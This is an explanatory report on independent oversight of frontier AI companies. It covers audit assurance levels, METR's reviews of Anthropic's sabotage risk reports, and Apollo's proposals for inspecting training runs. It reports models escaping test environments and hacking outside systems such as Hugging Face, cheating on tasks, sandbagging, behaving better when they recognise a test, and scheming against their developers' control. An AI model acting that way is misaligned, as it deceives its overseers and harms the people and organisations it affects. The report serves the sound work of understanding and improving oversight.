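# Independent oversight of AI companies: auditors, investigators and oversight committees, and what would make them trustworthy

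## What do auditors, journalists and oversight committees do, and why might AI need their equivalents?

Independent oversight of AI companies means that people outside a company's chain of command examine its conduct and report what they find. An organisation that does this is an oversight body. Most countries already oversee other powerful organisations this way. Auditors check the accounts of listed companies, investigators examine aircraft crashes, journalists follow leaks, and legislative committees question ministers and chief executives. The debate about AI mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and the few companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies publish a lot about their products, including "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, but they write these documents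 themselves, and outsiders can check only part of what is in them.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can learn about a publicly sold model from customer complaints, academic tests and competitors' analysis. They get no such signals about a model that a company keeps for its own staff, a practice known as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the European Union's AI rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law. They found that none of the four would let regulators independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. The two state laws require summaries of the risks from internal use but don't require anyone independent to verify them. The federal bill would let officials request code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make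 up a model), but only if they already knew which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because regulators need information to conduct oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing begins.

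The hidden models can differ a lot from the public ones. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems do things no customer's copy can do, such as launch a training run. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers interviewed for Fortune in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The internal models are also more capable. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to calculate that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points above its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. This is one forum author's calculation for one company, and it was possible only because METR had data from inside.

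In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece in the journal Science, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. A hacked organisation might have noticed an intruder, but it could hardly have worked out which experiment the intruder came from. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts these incidents with new mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced that summer, with proofs that other people could check. Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls the widening gap between what AI can do and what anyone can check "verification asymmetry". A proof contains what is needed to check it,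 whereas the evidence that a model is safe consists largely of test results, logs and training records, which stay in the company.

Voluntary disclosure by AI companies remains incomplete and may be shrinking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Developers were least open about training data, training compute and the effects of models after release. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Meta had released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

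### Why some of it should stay secret

Hardly anyone proposes making the companies publish everything, although that would be the simplest remedy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons against it: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies have an interest in making this argument, but *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), raises similar concerns. It lists trade secrets, controls against misuse, and the privacy of people whose personal data an evaluator might see among the things that outside access can put at risk.

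Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider the risks of disclosing each item of information. A detailed account of safeguards could help an adversary get round them, or help a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) do so. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. For most such items, they recommend giving the public a high-level summary and giving regulators or trusted third parties the details. They admit that a regulator may still dislike what it reads. That seems a poor reason for secrecy, but an outsider who sees only the summary can't tell whether the details were withheld for that reason or a good one.

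Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their held-out test questions secret, since a company that had seen them could train its model on the answers.

A company can mislead the public by publishing selectively, even if every statement it publishes is true. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, which readers of the public version could not have known. When companies withhold material, the public needs somebody to examine that material on its behalf.

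### Audit, evaluation, verification, assurance

People in the field often use the words "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of AI companies, offers the most careful definitions. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An evaluation, as most AI researchers use the word, tests what a model can do or tends to do, but Brundage and colleagues also include measurements of the organisation. An audit systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate and whether it meets the relevant standards. Evaluations can feed into an audit but cannot replace one, because a model may pass every test while the company leaves its weights easy to steal.

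Assurance is the degree of justified confidence an audit gives its readers. An auditor who relies on documents the company chose provides less assurance than one who also interviews staff and inspects the systems directly.

It also matters who does the checking. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out the conventional scheme:

- In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product.
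- In a second-party audit, the other side of a contract does it, or hires someone to. A public authority that checks an AI tool for bias before buying it is an example.
- In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly independent" body does it, usually against standards fixed in advance.

The word "ostensibly" is needed because Raji and colleagues count as third-party both the FDA's review of a medical AI tool and a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, for which Facebook hired the assessor. They therefore also distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, by people with no such tie, so a hired auditor can be a third party without being external. Brundage and colleagues also require that a third-party audit of a frontier company involve deep access to non-public information, so testing a chatbot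 through its public website does not qualify.

### Four watchdogs compared

Audits are only one way of holding an organisation to account. Raji and colleagues note that journalists' work, despite its impact, does not conventionally count as auditing. The table compares four kinds of watchdog in their usual form, though details vary between countries.

| Watchdog | Who lets them in | What they can compel | To whom they report | What follows a bad finding |
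|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The company, by contract, sometimes because the law requires an audit | Little, though an auditor can refuse to sign | The company's board, and the public in shorter form | The company fixes the fault, or investors, insurers and customers take fright |
| Investigative journalist | Nobody, though insiders may talk | Nothing | Readers | Public pressure, sometimes lawsuits or hearings; nobody has to act |
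| Accident investigator | The law, once an accident has happened | Records, physical evidence and testimony | The public and the industry's regulator | Safety recommendations, which others may adopt or decline |
| Oversight committee | The legislature that set it up | Witnesses and documents, often on pain of a penalty | The legislature and the public | New laws, changed budgets, referral to prosecutors |

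Auditors get the deepest access. Financial auditors routinely read material that a company would never publish, and Brundage and colleagues take this as proof that outsiders can review highly sensitive information without leaking it. But AI assessors need the company's invitation. They work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. As examples of how financial auditing can fail, Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses exposed the danger of auditors drawing most of their revenue from a few large clients.

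Journalists can investigate a company without its permission. In November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, about models that neither company had put on sale. The sources' testimony is good evidence that well-placed people are worried, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because neither Mills nor the readers could test them. The best-known successes of outside scrutiny came where testing was possible. Raji and colleagues list work by journalists, academics and campaigners on algorithms for hiring, tenant screening and criminal justice, which led to moratoriums, lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products. Those systems were already being used to make decisions about people, so outsiders could measure their effects. Outsiders have much less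 to examine when only a company's own engineers use a model.

Accident investigators start from a known harm and work backwards to its cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has already analysed crashes of self-driving cars. It can demand evidence that journalists can't, and it has engineers to interpret it. But investigators need to know that an accident happened. Plane crashes are hard to hide, whereas the AI incidents of summer 2026 became public because the companies chose to report them. Investigations also come too late for the first victims. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

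An oversight committee can act without a company's invitation and without waiting for an accident. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers took up Google's delay in releasing documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model because the company had publicly committed to releasing it. Committees tend to lack expertise, however. Legislators are generalists with small staffs, and their power to demand documents is of limited use if they do not know which documents exist. They do better when someone else has already investigated. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a committee of the US House of Representatives published its own investigation of how Boeing had designed, developed and marketed the aircraft. Brundage and colleagues treat the case as a warning against letting manufacturers certify themselves.

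### Why existing watchdogs may not be enough

Established watchdogs already oversee some AI products. The FDA approves medical devices that contain AI, and crash investigators deal with cars. But a frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and help to design its successor, and no sector's inspector is responsible for its developer as a whole. Governments could oversee these companies themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to match the industry's pace, and would prefer private auditors under public supervision. Farley and Lansang (2025) take a similar position in *AI Auditing*, favoring professional auditors, established standards and legally required audits.

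There is a case against hurrying. Raji and colleagues warn that badly designed audits can reduce accountability, because a company can use a pass on a narrow test to hide a wider failure. Their example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a civil liberties organisation's test method, while it faced legal action over where it had got its pictures of faces. The accuracy claim, even if true, was irrelevant to that complaint. The information gap remains, so this is an argument for designing audits carefully rather than going without them. But a weak oversight body could leave the public worse informed than having none at all.

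### Two senses of "digital" oversight

A "digital" oversight institution can be a human institution that watches digital systems. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), for example, proposes a US federal board that would help agencies monitor the data systems of the companies they regulate. *Algorithms under scrunity*, an opinion post from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues for "AI observatories", in which researchers, campaigners and affected communities document what AI systems do to people. Observatories have no legal powers and depend on publicity and persuasion.

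The phrase can also mean an institution in which AI does part of the work. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025) describes people setting the standards and interpreting the results while AI does the large-scale checking. One body can be digital in both senses. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system might summarise documents too sensitive for a company to give to its human auditors. Anyone relying on that audit would also be relying on the AI's summary.

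### Trust and trustworthiness

An oversight body is trustworthy to the extent that its access, competence and independence justify trusting it. People may still distrust a careful auditor or trust a careless one. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the public's habit of reading an audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, which is more than auditors undertake to provide.

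## How would an audit of an AI company work, and how much confidence could it give?

In early December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The most detailed plan for what such auditors might do is one Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026.

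Its lead author, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser and left in October 2024. When the proposal came out, he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote audits and develop standards for them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI doesn't intend to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions plans for some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

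AVERI can't make anyone undergo an audit. Brundage told Kahn that pressure to do so might come from business customers, insurers, investors or governments. One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes its own AI standards and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also donated, and several of the companies have offered free use of their models. No donor supplies most of the budget, but some of AVERI's backers have an interest in audits becoming common.

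### What the auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack or a terrorist using one to develop a weapon.
- Unintended behaviour, which ranges from a coding assistant that deletes important files to a model that pursues goals its developers never chose.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customer data.
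- "Emergent social phenomena", the authors' term for harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI without fitting neatly under misuse or malfunction. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is an example.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong. The list covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did no very significant harm. It leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, because auditors would struggle to trace those to one company's decisions. The list is still broader than the law in some respects. The researchers think neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers emergent social phenomena, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would skip the subject.

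For each kind of risk, the auditor would examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how its staff make decisions about safety. Hardware matters partly because unaccounted-for computing power may have been used for a model the company didn't disclose.

Most outside assessments so far have covered a single model. The authors describe four "abstraction errors" that they think this makes more likely, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company.

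An auditor may test the flagship product and never see a riskier system elsewhere in the company. This is called portfolio blindness, and the gap between Anthropic's public and internal models suggests it is a practical problem. Configuration drift occurs when the company changes something after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter. The auditor's conclusion then no longer applies to the product, even if the model itself is identical.

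A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request but help a user who splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them across several accounts. Researchers demonstrated this method before anyone caught criminals or spies using it. Judging a system by its parts can overstate the risk too, because a worrying model may do little harm behind strong controls.

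The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but its research computers poorly. Anyone who steals the model's weights can then run it without the safeguards that the auditor found effective. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

These are good reasons to look at the whole company, but few people have experience doing this. As of January 2026, the authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

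### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because a company-wide audit could be shallow or deep. A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An AAL-1 audit gives "limited assurance" about one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has black-box access, which means it can question the model and study its answers but not inspect its internals. The company provides several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and lets the auditor switch off safety filters and read the reasoning the model writes before answering. It also provides an organisation chart, a few internal documents and written statements about training, which the auditor takes largely on trust. This is enough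 to rule out dangerous abilities that standard tests would reveal and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its paperwork, but not to find a secret training run or an ability that only a very skilled tester could bring out.

AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes at least months and also covers the company's wider practices. The auditor gets a partial view of the models' workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor can then repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers are getting the model that was tested. Such an audit could expose negligence, selectively reported results and rules that staff ignore. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively lying.

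At AAL-3, "high assurance", the auditor stops assuming good faith. The lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model (its weights and internal workings) and may examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring runs throughout, and evaluators embedded in the company can supplement it. By accounting for all the company's computing power, the auditor could rule out any large undisclosed training run, along with most other concealment. The auditor has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one member of the audit team is honest and competent. The paper acknowledges that a very suspicious outsider still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were extreme.

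AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China that neither side trusts the other to keep. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously and make unannounced inspections. They would use tamper-evident logs, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who reported hidden computing power. They could detect deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs. The teams would still have to trust that nobody had invented a wholly new way to cheat or found a flaw in long-studied cryptography.

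When the authors wrote, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 "very difficult" at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their summary describes both as not yet feasible. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they called both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but a company determined to deceive its auditors could pass an audit at either level.

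The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for companies that raise billions, so cost is unlikely to keep the leading developers from reaching AAL-3. It is harder to prove that the auditor has seen everything, since an employee can, for example, carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

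### A real case: METR and Anthropic's sabotage reports

Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic "sabotage risk report", from October 2025, among the first audits at the lowest level, AAL-1. Three of the proposal's many authors work at METR, so this is not an independent judgment. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

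In an earlier statement, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It still calls its Anthropic documents "reviews", but its work now includes reading confidential material, questioning the company and publicly grading its claims.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It might, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or tamper with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to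 the next.

Over about two months, METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of test data. They also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken its dangerous abilities. To test Anthropic's answers, they asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. They managed only one interview before publication, which turned up no substantial inconsistency, but one employee can't confirm much.

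The checklist did lead to a correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that an outsider's questions can improve a company's reporting. But METR depended on Anthropic to search its own records, and a dishonest company could have repeated its first answer.

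METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also recorded nine minor and three significant issues, down from seventeen and six in an earlier draft because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. Two of the significant issues were that the model might conceal bad goals without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that it might recognise when it was being tested. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage.

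METR's next review was faster, and its disagreements with Anthropic went deeper. Anthropic sent METR its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR finished its updated review on 4 March. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drew on five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to how Anthropic reached it.

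METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Many of them put the model in invented situations, and a model that recognises this may behave better than it otherwise would. The tests had already missed some misbehaviour. In its own trials, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although the conditions differed. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

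Later research adds to this worry. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

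METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

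METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been on public sale for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, and an auditor would not have it when examining a model before its release or one that a company keeps for its own staff.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's criticisms, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review, which covers the original report. This is sensible, because someone who read only the later review would underestimate how much METR had found. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, a power METR hopes to remove from future agreements.

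Both reviews cover sabotage by a model, which is one part of one of the four risk categories, rather than the company as a whole. The public can't learn from METR's agreement whether Anthropic is good at stopping terrorists from misusing its products.

### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose that an auditor gives a company a favourable report. How much more confident should a reader become? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

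posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% confidence means odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds describe the reader's view before the audit, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. P(pass if safe) is the probability that the auditor passes a company that is safe, and P(pass if unsafe) is the probability that the auditor passes one that isn't.

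As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader is 50% confident that a company is safe, and an auditor passes 95% of safe companies and 50% of unsafe ones. If the company passes, the odds that it is safe rise from even to 1.9 to 1 (95 divided by 50), or about 66%. If the auditor passed only 10% of unsafe companies, a pass would raise the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. Both auditors pass the same share of safe companies, but a pass from the second is much stronger evidence because that auditor passes far fewer unsafe ones.

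The reader's starting point matters as well:

| Confidence before the audit | After a pass from an auditor who passes 50% of unsafe companies | After a pass from an auditor who passes 10% of unsafe companies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% |

A sceptic who starts at 20% is still below 50% after a pass from the laxer auditor. This may be why audits that satisfy a company's admirers often fail to convince its critics, even when both are reasoning correctly.

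The calculation also shows why AAL-3 would be such a large step. Suppose half of all unsafe companies are careless and half are deceitful. An auditor who assumes honesty might pass only 10% of the careless ones but 95% of the deceitful ones. This auditor would pass about 53% of unsafe companies overall, and a favourable report would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to only about 64%. Even after months of hard work, the auditor may be no more useful to the reader than the lax one in the first example. If deceit is rare, AAL-2 is worth far more than this, so the value of the cheaper audits depends heavily on how honest one thinks AI companies are.

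Favourable reports from different auditors are not always independent evidence, because two auditors who rely on the same false statement from the company will make the same mistake.

It is hard to find out how often an auditor passes companies that it shouldn't. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would show whether auditors agree, though both could be wrong. A more direct test is to plant a fault, as in "model organism" trials, where researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether auditors can discover how. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report cited such trials, in which the auditors had succeeded. METR thought the approach promising but was not very impressed by the results, because the planted behaviours were common and easy to trigger. The trials gave little evidence about whether auditors would find rarer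 or subtler faults, and they tested only how well auditors examine a model, which is one part of examining a company.

### Objections

Critics can reasonably ask what standard an auditor would use. In September 2026 Krywko wrote that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and for now would judge companies against the companies' own policies, existing laws and industry practice while auditors and others develop something better. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations, is a start. It covers access, conflicts of interest and limits on publication, among other things. Brundage, whose colleagues helped to write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

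This reply is only partly convincing, because a company that promises little can pass easily. The authors themselves complain that companies often make vague claims about their safeguards and set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. The December pledges have a similar weakness, since the auditors may arrive before there is much to audit against. According to Stan, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December but have until the end of January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place.

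Once standards exist, companies may learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure start to work on the measure instead of the thing it stands for. They add that standards usually take years to revise, while AI can change in months. They propose setting fixed goals for an audit and letting auditors choose and update the methods. Because a company could then shop around for a lenient auditor, they also want a public body to accredit auditors and inspect their work. Financial auditing in the United States has had such a body since the Enron scandal, and its inspectors still complain of box-checking.

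More access alone won't stop box-ticking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people. The pilot review supports this up to a point, because the answer about training pressure would have stood if METR had accepted the completed checklist and asked nothing more.

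The danger of false reassurance is harder to address. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope, its assurance level and what the auditor couldn't examine, and that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower status when the company makes an important change. These are good rules that would help insurers and regulators, who read the details, but it is less clear that they would help anyone else. AI auditing could easily develop the same expectations gap as financial auditing, since a headline that a company has "passed its safety audit" will probably leave out that the audit was at AAL-1.

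Audits could also be too expensive for smaller firms. A bill of $300,000 would hardly trouble Google, but the proposal acknowledges that some start-ups might give up on launching a product if they had to undergo even the lightest audit. To limit this problem, it would apply only to developers whose general-purpose systems are within a year of the state of the art. AAL-2 would apply to a smaller group, perhaps those that had come within three months of it. Regulators could also grant quick exemptions, and automation might bring prices down. However, exemptions are risky because a small firm can build a dangerous model. And if audits remain voluntary, careful companies will pay for them and be at a financial disadvantage to careless competitors.

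For now, a shortage of auditors may limit audits more than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and AI companies can outbid auditors for most of the people who could fill those roles. Brundage told Kahn that his solution is to assemble mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. At AVERI's launch, he also worried that unrealistic deadlines would lead auditors to churn out "low-grade audits", and six of the world's largest technology companies now have less than four weeks to hire an auditor.

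## What does an overseer need to see, and what has it been allowed to see?

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels differ mostly in how much the company lets an auditor see. In practice, each company negotiates access with each overseer, and the terms changed quickly during 2026. In February, METR was reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report largely from documents and written answers. By November, six METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal systems, and OpenAI had agreed to let in staff from four outside organisations.

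### What each kind of access can answer

Anyone can study a model that is on sale or whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, that METR tested without their developers' involvement. Such tests show what a released product can do but not how the developer made it, and asking the developer may not help. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had said little more than that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

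Developers also let chosen outsiders query models before release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. This black-box access lets an overseer assess whether a model is too dangerous to release while the company can still withhold it. If the company also switches off the safeguards, the tester can measure what the model can do without them. But the tester sees only the model's answers, so it is hard to tell a model that is deliberately underperforming from one that lacks the ability.

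A model's written reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, can help to tell these apart. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, says that much of what researchers know about "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, comes from reading this reasoning. IAPS also warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in human-readable text.

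If the traces are missing or misleading, an evaluator with white-box access can look for evidence inside the model. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has argued for such access for years. Its *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets the goal of establishing whether a system behaves in a certain way and why. Apollo Research (2026) added a second reason, that some models recognise tests, a problem METR had raised about Claude Opus 4.6. However, white-box access is only as useful as the methods for interpreting a model's internals.

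Training records let an overseer ask how a model came to be the way it is. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A finished model could hide its scheming if it chose its moments well and researchers couldn't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might give it away. Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection:

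- Tests of checkpoints show whether a worrying tendency appeared during training and then vanished from view.
- Inspections of training data show where the tendency came from. A single faulty dataset is easier to fix than a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks.
- Reviews of the training process show what the developer did about it. Developers often notice a problem, adjust the training and carry on. Each adjustment may be sensible, but a long series of them can select for a model that merely looks well behaved.

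Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is "very uncertain" about this. Nobody yet knows how much corrective adjustment is too much. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in demand for them. Its stronger argument is that assessors can work while the training is still running, so they needn't delay a release.

None of this would reveal a model the company left off its list. Brundage and colleagues note that to find one, an overseer needs records of how the company used its computing power. Those records could also show whether the company devotes as much computing power to safety research as it promises.

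Interviews with staff help an overseer learn which records to ask for and whether people follow the written rules. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

An overseer who works on site can combine all of these and follow up on a surprising answer the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders stress-tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in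 both exercises. This is some of the best evidence that deep access is useful, because the companies had built these systems themselves and still missed the flaws.

### Apollo's case for looking earlier

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons this is not enough.

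Some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while only the company's own staff are using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from Apollo, pointed out that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm, and testing the model alone does not assess those. A final problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested.

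Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face hack. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test a model, so a final test would have come too late. An embedded evaluator might have prevented the hack, but only if they had been watching the right experiment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing a model whenever it overtakes the previous best during training, gains a significant new tool, or becomes more capable because of outside research. That would catch some early problems without embedding anyone in the company.

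Apollo's own design starts from specific claims about a company's models, which the assessors then try to confirm or refute. An outsider can examine confidential records and report only whether the claim holds, so the company gains credibility without giving up its secrets. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control or the alignment of its successors:

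1. Training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. If the reasoning would be undetectable, then finding no subversion in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there was none. The claims also require different amounts of access to check. One well-documented case is enough to refute the third claim, but to confirm it an assessor would need something close to complete records of how staff had used the models. An assessor with partial access can therefore refute a company's claim more easily than confirm it. The method also covers only what someone has made a claim about, so the choice of claims matters as much as the access.

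### Four companies at once

METR ran a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

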